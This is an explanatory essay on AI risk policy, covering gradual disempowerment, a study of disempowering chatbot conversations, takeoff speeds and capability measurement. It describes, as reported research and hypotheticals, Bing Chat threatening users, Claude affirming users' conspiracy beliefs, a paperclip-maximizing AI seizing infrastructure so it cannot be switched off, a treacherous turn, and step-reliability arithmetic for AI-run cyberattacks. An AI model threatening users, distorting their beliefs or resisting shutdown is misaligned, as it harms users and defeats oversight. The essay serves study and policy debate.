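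Cybersecurity gives some reason for optimism. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders had better access to their own systems and used the same programs to find and fix flaws. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers, unlike businesses, don't have to slowly adopt AI across an organization. Slow adoption therefore offers little protection against misuse, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk.

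Resilience could appeal to people with very different forecasts. Three of the four groups of measures in the 2025 essay should help however AI develops. They include early warning systems, whistleblower protection and support for a free press. The fourth group includes releasing models openly, which could make a superintelligence harder to control.

Governments have done little of this work, and Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. It requires many agencies to cooperate, while an executive order needs only one signature. Resilience also fits awkwardly with an argument based on measurement. A hospital can count the phishing emails its filters block, but nobody can count the deaths avoided if better screening of DNA orders prevents a pandemic. Some of the money for resilience would have to go to dangers that nobody has yet experienced, as people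 worried about sudden catastrophe also recommend.

### Looking where the light is

In an old joke, a drunk looks for his keys under a street lamp, far from where he dropped them, because the light is better there. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes a similar complaint about AI regulation.

They were responding to calls to hold back regulation until there was more evidence. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, saying that regulation must be based on "empirical evidence and science". That year Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments should adopt highly committal policies only if the evidence for the risks meets a high standard.

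Casper and colleagues answer that the available evidence is skewed. Researchers can easily spot a model insulting a demographic group, and developers can train it to stop, but the same model may still describe different groups in subtly biased ways. Companies also choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the cause. And a good safety record can mislead people. The space shuttle *Challenger* launched successfully nine times before its tenth launch ended in an explosion in 1986.

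This criticism uses subtle bias, a present harm, as an example, so it supports both studying extinction and spending more on gradual harms that are hard to measure.

Casper and colleagues see a resemblance to the tobacco industry, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. They report that five of the 17 authors had commercial affiliations that the article did not list. A note was later added to the article acknowledging that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. A conflict of interest is a good reason to check an argument, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

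Casper and colleagues propose that rules about what developers may do be treated differently from rules about how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is a "substantive" rule, while requiring a nutrition label is a "process" rule. Limited evidence may be a reason to delay a ban, but it is also a reason to require labels sooner, because labels produce information. They list 15 process measures for AI, including registering advanced models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

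Developers might object that the paperwork is a burden and could lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that leading developers have already promised some of the most demanding parts. They add that if the information persuades legislators to go further, evidence is shaping policy as it should.

The two sides now agree on much of this. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend policies that generate evidence, and many advocates of evidence-based policy want governments to require more disclosure, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers from legal threats. The two sides still disagree about dangers that might not produce clear evidence in time, even with disclosure.

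Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" because AI capabilities are improving quickly while evidence about the risks emerges slowly. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The right choice depends partly on which mistake would be easier to undo. A legislature can repeal a pointless reporting rule, but it can't reverse an extinction, and it may struggle to break up a monopoly that its own licensing system created. This favours early action when the rules are cheap and reversible, but gives much less guidance about a ban.

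### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

The 2026 edition of the safety report is narrower than the 2025 edition, which also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues chose to focus on risks from the most capable systems and to complement other assessments, including one by a UN scientific panel. Critics of work on existential risk have long complained about this kind of shift in attention.

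Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract the public from immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone.

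The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause such harm rose by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June. The table shows how the same headlines changed views of immediate harms, compared with the control group. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses.

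| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
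| Size of the impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Size of the impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the May result for impact suggests distraction, and it did not reappear in the larger June study. The unadjusted p-value implies that the June result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A large distraction effect therefore looks unlikely, but a small one is still possible. In June, people in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

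The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the study as proof that existential risk does not distract from immediate harms. Hoes more carefully told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

The experiments can't show how interest in existential risk affects budgets. A respondent can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but money a foundation spends on one is no longer available for the other. The participants were also members of the public who had read a few headlines, whereas the distraction argument is largely about funders, legislators and researchers. Testing the argument would mean comparing grants, hiring or legislative hearings before and after a surge of interest in existential risk.

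Attention to present harms might also help people who worry about catastrophe. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public pressure for AI governance. They conclude from earlier research and a test of messages on 1,063 people that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Some of that concern might lead to support for stronger oversight of AI in general, though a voter who wants protection from a harmful chatbot may have no interest in a global halt.

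## The case that gradual harms can themselves end in catastrophe

Arguments for prioritizing either sudden catastrophes or measured harms mostly treat the two as separate problems that compete for money. Some researchers think the two are connected, because gradual harms that each look recoverable could combine into one that isn't. If so, a funder who ignores gradual harms to focus on preventing extinction may be overlooking one of the ways extinction could happen.

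### Two routes to the same end

Kasirzadeh starts from Toby Ord's view that an existential catastrophe is by nature "a single decisive event". The usual example is Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes over computers, factories and power grids, partly so that nobody can switch it off, and each gain makes the next one easier. Kasirzadeh uses the term "decisive hypothesis" for the idea that existential risk takes this form.

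Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions add up until an event that a healthier society might have survived triggers a collapse. The hypothesis does not require any AI system to be superintelligent.

Kasirzadeh's systems analysis divides the process into four stages:

1. *Perturbation.* Something goes wrong in one place, such as a bug in an AI model.
2. *Propagation.* The effects travel to whatever depends on it, such as other software that uses the model's output.
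3. *Cascade.* The failures amplify each other. One system's mistake becomes another's input, or a disturbance comes back round to where it started and grows with each circuit.
4. *Transition.* The whole system reaches a threshold, and a small extra push changes it abruptly.

In the decisive version, one superintelligence that can reach everything causes all the disruption. In the accumulative version, many AI systems cause local trouble in some sectors. Society partly recovers after each round, but becomes a little less able to correct itself.

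In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Vredenburgh compares this loss of resilience to the build-up to a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from the others, so individual failures did little damage and didn't lead to stricter rules. When reserves had fallen low enough, a shock that the banks would previously have absorbed could bring down the system.

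### A perfect storm in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a thought experiment called the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement.

In this story, deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible by 2040. Criminals hijack household devices and use them to attack power grids, while small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs. Both democracies and dictatorships monitor their citizens, who have learned to censor themselves.

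Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks also begin to fail. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

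The figures are invented, and Kasirzadeh gives no probability for the scenario. It is useful because it shows how familiar harms could make a disaster worse. A country with trusted news and stable banks would still suffer badly in a long blackout, but its people could cooperate more easily on repairs.

But the attack that triggers the collapse cuts power on three continents, which would be an emergency in any society. Someone worried about sudden catastrophe could therefore reasonably count the scenario as an example of one. The accumulative hypothesis would be more convincing if a much smaller shock could cause the same collapse.

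Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble can spread quickly, but much weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because economies recovered and the connections that spread the virus also helped to distribute vaccines.

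### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe that doesn't need a trigger. It argues that governments, economies and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because these institutions depend on people. People influence them openly by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because the institutions wouldn't work without them.

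A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives it a reason to educate its people and avoid provoking them. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. Companies need workers, and they need customers with wages to spend. Labour has received around 60% of US GDP for more than a century.

If AI does most of the work, this dependence disappears. A government could live on taxes from AI companies and enforce its decisions with machines that never refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which get much of their income from sources such as oil. These governments rely less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. But this outcome isn't automatic, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

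Gradual harms could end in catastrophe without anyone planning it. A company whose staff check every decision may lose business to a faster rival that lets AI decide, and a country that limits AI to protect its citizens' influence may fall behind one that doesn't. This could happen even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so research on making individual systems obey their designers would not be enough to prevent it.

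Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than ever but have little say in how society develops. In "absolute disempowerment", AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so people struggle to meet basic needs and humanity could go extinct. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity would go extinct as a result of gradually ceding control to AI. This estimate was a personal judgement and much higher than the survey medians for AI catastrophe.

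The state could tax AI and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them. The payments would solve an economic problem but make a political one worse. Living on investments might not protect people either. The English landed aristocracy was rich and powerful when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

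The AI safety researcher Christiano (2019) had described a related danger in *What failure looks like*. He expected machine learning to make society much better at reaching goals that are easy to measure, at the expense of more important goals that are hard to measure. Suppose schools use AI tutors to raise test scores. At first, higher scores mean children are learning more. Eventually the tutors become so good at preparing children for the test that scores keep rising while learning stalls. If the same happened with company profits and government targets, most official figures could improve while life got worse.

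Christiano calls this first half of his argument "going out with a whimper". In the second half, he argues that AI systems that seek influence could turn the slow decline into a sudden breakdown.

A LessWrong post, *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, questions whether the first half is likely enough to worry about. People do replace bad targets. If teenagers with excellent scores can't write a letter, employers will complain and the school board can change the test. But this works only if someone can judge the result without relying on the score. Similarly, a safety funder who pays only for reductions in countable harms may get good figures and miss the damage that matters most.

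### Why accumulating harm is hard to see

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) argues that safety assessments tend to miss harm that builds up through repeated use. According to its "Trajectory Neglect Thesis", researchers underestimate this harm when they focus on vivid catastrophes, single AI outputs and identifiable incidents.

In one hypothetical case, someone keeps asking an AI assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and plausible and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who read the replies one at a time could approve them all. But over many conversations, the assistant keeps confirming the same interpretation, and the user finds it harder to consider any other.

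Li and colleagues give three reasons why this kind of harm is hard to see. The first is its low salience. Most people can picture a nuclear war, and a tester can copy a dangerous answer into a report, but someone who slowly loses confidence in their own judgement leaves no such record.

It is also hard to establish what caused a gradual harm. A person who becomes isolated while using a chatbot may be isolated because of it, or may have turned to it out of loneliness. Li and colleagues cite a four-week trial that assigned people to different kinds of chatbot conversation. The assigned kind made no significant difference to the outcomes measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so the trial can't show that the chatbot caused this.

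The third reason is that harm is hard to measure. Researchers have to decide which changes count as harm, how long to follow people and whom to compare them with. Averages can also hide harm to a minority. In one study of teenagers, social media use was associated with better mood for some, worse mood for others, and little or no difference for the rest.

A harm can be gradual without being measurable. This weakens one of the main arguments for putting measured harms first, that funders can see whether their spending works. A hospital can count the sepsis cases its software misses, but nobody has a comparable measure of how much influence citizens have over their government.

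Familiar statistics could even be reassuring while a serious harm is developing. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation and then collapse before AI can do every job. A labour ministry that relied on wage figures would see good news for years before the collapse. Funders who divide their budgets between measurable present harms and sudden future ones may have no category that covers a harm like this.

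Li and colleagues do not claim that accumulating harms matter more than existential threats, or that heavy use of AI is necessarily harmful. AI companions, for example, can make people feel less lonely for a while. The thesis is a reason to look for harm where ordinary tests would miss it, including through longer studies of users. It is not evidence that any particular harm exists, since the statistics can look the same whether a harm is hidden or imaginary. Critics may object that such studies are expensive and delay useful products. Li and colleagues answer that the amount of evidence required should depend on the product, so a tool for a single task would need much less than a permanent personal adviser.

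### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure one form of gradual harm directly. They call users "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. The two lead authors work at Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude.

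The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, they used AI models to read the conversations. A small model removed those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, most of the ratings describe the potential for disempowerment. The researchers also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually happened, such as a user expressing regret.

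| What the ratings found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis | about 1 in 300 |
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076%, or 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048%, or 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or 1 in 5,600 |
| Signs that a user had adopted value judgements not their own | none found |

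In some of the worst conversations, Claude told users that they really were the victims of a conspiracy. Other users sent messages drafted by Claude to romantic partners or relatives and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These cases are rare. About 0.076% of conversations had severe potential to distort users' beliefs, but at that rate a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily. Moderate or severe potential for distortion of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

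The researchers also examined over 500,000 older conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, most sharply around June 2025. This may be partly because more people were discussing personal subjects, but the share also rose within the riskiest subjects. The new Claude models released around that time may have contributed. Users may also have become more willing to talk about their problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The researchers can't distinguish between these explanations with this data.

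Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with potential for disempowerment more often than to conversations in general. Ratings were lower than usual where people showed signs of having acted against their values, but higher than usual where they had adopted distorted beliefs. A company that judged its assistant by user approval might therefore make it worse for users, which resembles the problem Christiano described. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to predict which answers people will prefer on 360 artificial prompts designed to provoke disempowering answers. Selecting answers with this model did not greatly change the share that were disempowering.

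The study has serious limits. It covers one company's assistant and looks at each conversation separately, so it can't follow a person over months. The AI ratings were within one level of human ratings over 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale this counts "moderate" as a match for "severe". The figures for actual harm are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot. The definition of disempowerment also leaves out most lost skills, so someone who can no longer find their way without GPS doesn't count as disempowered.

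Even perfect figures would be little evidence of whether governments and companies are coming to need people less. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest a possible link. People working with AI assistants may outcompete people working alone, and if the assistants distort their users' values, more and more of the work that shapes society could reflect those distortions. The study doesn't test this. It is good evidence that some gradual harms are real and can be partly measured, but only weak evidence that they could lead to an existential catastrophe.

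### Whether institutions would adapt in time

Gradual change should give people time to object, so the claim that their losses would become permanent needs a separate argument. Sienicki and Sienicki say that people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Evidence that people increasingly rely on AI is relevant mainly to the first condition.

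Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues underestimate resistance. The feedback loops they describe only make matters worse, as if people would do little while society declined. In Kasirzadeh's account, for example, citizens resist surveillance and the government responds with more of it. New technology has often provoked organised opposition. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and in 2023 Hollywood writers demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. China, the European Union and the United States also regulate AI differently, which makes it less likely that people everywhere would lose influence in the same way.

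Jedlička's alternative includes the possibility of violent conflict, perhaps before the most powerful AI exists, because people will react to what they expect it to do. Governments may crush a revolt and end up stronger. Jedlička also accepts that early choices can become very hard to reverse, as with railway gauges, and that some harms become apparent only when a technology is deeply entrenched, as with fossil fuels. Earlier societies escaped such traps, but that doesn't guarantee that we will escape this one.

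Kulveit and colleagues' stronger reply is that AI could remove the power on which resistance depends. A strike hurts an employer only while the employer needs the workers. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and replacing them with machines would remove that check. The example of the textile workers, known as Luddites, doesn't settle the matter, since Jedlička grants that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect.

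People might also lose the ability to take back control. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a chain of events in which institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more decisions to AI. People then get less practice at making these decisions and eventually can't challenge them. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), each decision to delegate may be sensible for whoever makes it. The same paper says humanity has been resilient partly because its parts tend to fail in different ways. If most banks, hospitals and ministries came to rely on a few similar AI models, they could all make the same mistake at once.

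The outcome may depend on whether people notice the harm before they lose the power to correct it. They have the most bargaining power while institutions still need them, but their loss of influence is also hardest to see then. If AI replaced translators this year and nurses 30 years later, the nurses would have plenty of warning and could still strike, but they might not have that chance if it replaced both within five years. The argument that gradual harms become irreversible is therefore much stronger if "gradual" means a few years rather than several decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades, so they have good reason to be less worried.

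Historical evidence can't settle this, because no large society has ever stopped needing its people's work. Rentier states are the closest comparison, and even they need human officials, soldiers and police.

### What would change for regulators and funders

Kasirzadeh concludes that the two types of risk need different oversight. For decisive risk, Kasirzadeh recommends central control similar to the rules on nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI projects and a coordinated emergency response, and for accumulative risk, a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for problems that could spread between banks. Kasirzadeh wants both, and wants safety researchers to give as much attention to how social harms combine as to how a superintelligence might fail.

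Equal attention to the accumulative and decisive hypotheses is hard to justify from the paper alone. Kasirzadeh sees "no inherent reason" to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible, but that doesn't make the two equally likely, or research on them equally useful. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that nobody has good methods for telling when accumulated damage is close to a dangerous threshold, or for calculating the combined effect of many small risks.

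Vredenburgh points out that accumulative risk would remain even if AI stopped improving, because companies and governments could keep deploying existing AI. Halting the development of more powerful AI, as Barnett and Scher want, would therefore not be enough. Vredenburgh also thinks that accidents are less likely to prompt action on some accumulative risks, since the affected system may absorb every shock until it is close to collapse.

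The stress tests that central banks have used since the 2008 financial crisis may be a better model. These tests check whether a bank could still meet its obligations after a severe shock, such as a sharp fall in house prices. A health regulator could similarly check whether a hospital could treat patients for a week without its AI systems. The regulator wouldn't need to know how likely such a failure is. Statistical signs that a system is nearing a threshold might also help.

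Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. They also propose taxes on AI revenue and requirements for human oversight of critical decisions. They regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, because the more profit a rule prevents, the more reason companies have to evade it. They say no one has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment, so a funder persuaded by the argument would mostly be paying for research at first.

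Vredenburgh identifies a further difficulty with the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that governments should avoid policies that carry a significant chance of very serious harm. The result of applying it depends on how many decisions a government considers together. Suppose a government has to decide whether to approve 200 uses of AI, each of which independently adds a 0.05% chance of disaster. Each may look safe enough on its own to approve for its benefits, but together they create a risk of about 9.5%. The principle doesn't specify whether to assess the uses separately or as a group, so a regulator that reviewed them one at a time could follow it faithfully and approve all 200.

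## Whether dangerous capabilities and harms arrive in jumps

Small AI harms reliably predict later, larger ones only if capabilities and harms both grow smoothly. Suppose AI-assisted fraud cost a country $1 billion last year and $2 billion this year, while each new model was slightly better at fraud than the last. A regulator could reasonably plan for about $4 billion next year, and defences that work now would probably still help. But if the next model could break into banks by itself, this year's fraud figures would not reliably predict next year's losses.

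Smooth progress would give people who study present harms a much better chance of learning something useful about future ones. Some surprises would still be possible. In a treacherous turn, for example, a system changes its behaviour while its abilities stay on trend.

### The takeoff debate

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Yudkowsky has long argued that it will be fast. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he reasoned that an AI able to improve its own design could use each improvement to find the next. He also pointed to evolution. Human brains are only three or four times as large as chimpanzees' and have a similar structure, but humans have landed on the Moon. A modest change in a mind's design can apparently make an enormous difference to its abilities.

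Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued for a slower transition because people can usually build a slightly worse version of something before the real thing, and a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would already change the world. Christiano also argued that AI need not repeat the jump in ability from chimpanzees to humans. Evolution never selected chimpanzees for inventing technology, so it left large, easy gains for later. AI companies try to make their models more useful all the time and should leave fewer such gains.

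Christiano defines takeoff as slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff could therefore be fast by ordinary standards, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent decades. The blog Astral Codex Ten, discussing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. Davidson predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

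So both sides expect upheaval, but they disagree about whether the world will already look very strange before the most dangerous systems exist. If Christiano is right, governments will have had a few hectic years of experience with powerful AI by then, whereas on Yudkowsky's view they may have had little more than they have now.

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, examined the older arguments for sudden emergence in a 2020 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours. He said they tended to rely on a "brain in a box" scenario, in which a single very capable system appears in an otherwise ordinary world. If progress is gradual, weaker systems should misbehave first, while people can still study and correct them, and many systems of similar ability should exist at once. Garfinkel thought the arguments for a jump were too loose to support as much of the case for worrying about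 AI as they did, though he didn't claim that a jump was impossible. Several companies now have models of similar ability, which fits the gradual scenario better than the brain in a box, although one of them could still pull ahead.

### Emergent abilities and the choice of score

Some experimental evidence came in 2022, when *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Wei and colleagues, compared models of different sizes. It called an ability emergent if small models lacked it and larger ones had it. Versions of GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems if they had fewer than about 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. At about that size, scores rose abruptly. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the rise.

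Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, suspected that the jumps in ability came from how the tests were scored. The usual score for arithmetic gives no credit unless the whole answer is right. When they measured how far each answer was from the correct one, the same kind of model improved smoothly with size. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. The researchers also made image-recognition models seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough score.

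Later work partly supported the original finding. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. The choice of score therefore explains many of the reported jumps, but probably not all.

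An all-or-nothing score is also sometimes the one that matters. A thief who gets seven digits of an eight-digit bank code right gets no money. Partial credit helps a forecaster see the thief getting closer, but the bank's losses will still jump from zero when the thief gets the last digit.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes a broader objection to talk of jumps. It argues that nobody has a scale for AI ability with equal steps, like degrees Celsius for temperature. A model that rises from 40% to 50% on a test may have learned something trivial or something that transforms what people can do with it. Scores can rank two models without showing how much better one is. If Lewis is right, there may be no answer to whether capability in general has jumped. A regulator can still ask about a particular ability with known consequences, such as whether a model can break into a bank without help.

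### How steady improvement can give a sudden result

Suppose a cyberattack takes 100 steps in a row and fails if any step fails. If an AI agent gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of finishing is 0.9 to the 100th power, or about 0.003%. At 99% per step, the chance is about 37%, and at 99.9%, it is about 90%. Going from 90% to 99% per step therefore makes the whole attack more than 13,000 times as likely to succeed, though the improvement might look modest to someone measuring a single step.

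The table shows the same attack if developers halve the error rate with each new model.

| Model | Errors per step | Chance of completing all 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 0.003% |
| Second | 5% | 0.6% |
| Third | 2.5% | 8% |
| Fourth | 1.25% | 28% |
| Fifth | 0.625% | 53% |
| Sixth | 0.3125% | 73% |

A tester who let the second model try the attack 100 times would more likely than not see no successes. The fourth model would succeed in more than a quarter of its attempts. A tester who had measured success on individual steps could have predicted this increase, but only if they also knew roughly how many steps the attack needed.

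Real tasks don't fit this arithmetic exactly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI, reports that on tasks that take human experts between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every failure were a random mistake, tasks of similar length should have had similar success rates. Many of the failures must have come from something the agent couldn't do at all, and slightly better reliability might not fix that.

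Agents can also correct themselves. An agent that is 90% reliable at each step but catches and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes is in effect 99% reliable. Learning to check its work could therefore raise its chance of completing the attack from almost nothing to 37%. This would be a true jump caused by one new skill, and a tester who had measured only uncorrected steps would have missed it.

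The same arithmetic can help defenders. If a bank has only a 1% chance of noticing an intruder at each step, it will notice the intruder in about 63% of 100-step attacks.

### What the latest measurements show

METR's time horizon is the best-known smooth measure of AI progress. METR times human experts on software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI agents, and estimates the length of task that an agent would complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a hyperbolic one, which would approach infinity at a fixed date.

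The growth of time horizons has since sped up from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold a year by early 2026, according to the blog post *METR Time Horizons*. The post forecasts slower growth once reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts, takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. This bears on the argument about chimpanzees, because developers changed what they were training models to do, much as evolution may have changed what it selected for, and the result was a steeper trend rather than one enormous leap. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, similarly saw no very large jumps that year, despite several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's.

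Measurement error could hide a moderate jump, however. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that the time horizon rose from about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. By AI Impacts' method of counting jumps in years of earlier progress, this put Opus 4.6 about six months ahead of the seven-month trend. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true gain could have been almost nothing, or enough to put the model about two years ahead. METR had too few long tasks to be more precise, and it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

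The trend in METR's time horizons is better established than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data under different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. A regulator who wants a rule to apply at, say, 40 hours would therefore have difficulty telling when a model had reached that threshold.

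METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were weaker on tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

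Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had also risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar, game-like environments, have risen far more abruptly. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% on the standard setup.

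These scores are weaker evidence of a jump in ability than they look. Scores start near zero on any test that is too hard for every current model, and a new test has no earlier trend to compare with. Solving an environment also takes many correct moves, so part of the rise may come from small gains in accuracy per move that compound, as in the 100-step arithmetic.

The difference between Astra's two scores may matter more to regulators. The same model gained 30 percentage points when people changed the software around it. An agency that tested a model once before release, using the standard setup, could badly underestimate what users would get it to do a month later.

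Harm may follow a different path from test scores, because a model that does well on tests can still be unreliable at real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research organization Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, and none met its standard for employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared AI companies' data on their internal work with time horizons extrapolated from general test scores. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

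The gap between AI's performance on tests and at work gives institutions more time, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but it could also lead to a sudden rise in harm. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. If a missing skill makes AI unreliable in thousands of different jobs, the first model to acquire it could become useful in all of them within weeks, to criminals as well as companies.

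### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

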